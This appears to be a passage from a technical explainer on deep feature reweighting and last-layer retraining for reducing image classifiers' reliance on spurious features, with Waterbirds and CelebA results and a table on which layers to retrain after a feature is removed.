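Someone with balanced data may not need to remove anything. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks normally, then replaced the last layer with one fitted to a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group. This method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by about four points on both. Delzer and Bender later compared DFR and other repairs with projection.

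DFR does not need units that each encode a single feature. Retraining the last layer can find weights that make the background's contributions from different units cancel, whereas pruning can only set a unit's contribution to zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues combined pruning and retraining to some extent. They had only about 500 balanced Waterbirds images for a layer of 2,048 units, so they penalised the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. A unit with zero weight no longer affects the prediction, much like a pruned one. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA, so most of the improvement came from reweighting.

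The new layer also worked better when it was fitted to images that the network had not trained on. When it was fitted to a balanced subset of the original training images, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that a network represents minority images it has trained on differently from new ones, so a classifier fitted to the old images works less well on new ones.

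Retraining more of the network did not help. The table gives worst-group accuracy after replacing different parts of the network and training them from scratch on the balanced images.

| Part retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The collapse on Waterbirds probably happened because there were too few images, not because the background feature returned. A whole network fine-tuned on the same balanced images reached 89.3% when it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

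Later work has clarified why DFR succeeds. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy sharply when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, but did not improve on ordinary training when the balance was the same. Some researchers had reported gains even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training data, which would have made retraining useful without any group labels. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that the training images had collapsed towards their class averages, so that fresh images would give a better classifier, but they found no support for this.

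Hill and colleagues also discuss two successful variants that need no group labels for the retraining step. One equalises the classes, and the other gives more weight to images the original network handles badly. They argue that both work because they indirectly improve the balance between groups.

Fitting a new last layer to biased data does not normally reduce reliance on a spurious feature, so the low gender match in the SHIFT result must come mainly from the removal. Removal can partly substitute for balanced data, but may be unnecessary when balanced data is available. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, where minority images were scarce, projection helped more than DFR did.

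### Which data and which frozen parts make retraining safe

Layers before the point of removal can learn to send the spurious feature through other units or directions. Later layers can use only the information that still reaches them, so they cannot restore a feature that has been completely removed. In a network with skip connections, however, the feature may bypass the layer where it was removed. The removal also has to stay in place during and after retraining.

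| Weights that can change | Biased data | Balanced data the network has not trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | Safe if almost none of the spurious feature reaches it | Safest choice, and may work without any removal |
| Layers after the removal | May strengthen whatever remains | Little reason to use the spurious feature, but needs more images |
| All layers | Likely to restore the feature | Little reason to restore it, but a small dataset may damage core features |

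"Balanced" data are data in which the spurious feature does not predict the label, and having equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds is not enough to ensure this. If only biased data are available, the safest option is to retrain only the last layer and keep the removal in place. Checking that this worked still requires testing the retrained model on some images of birds on backgrounds unusual for them.
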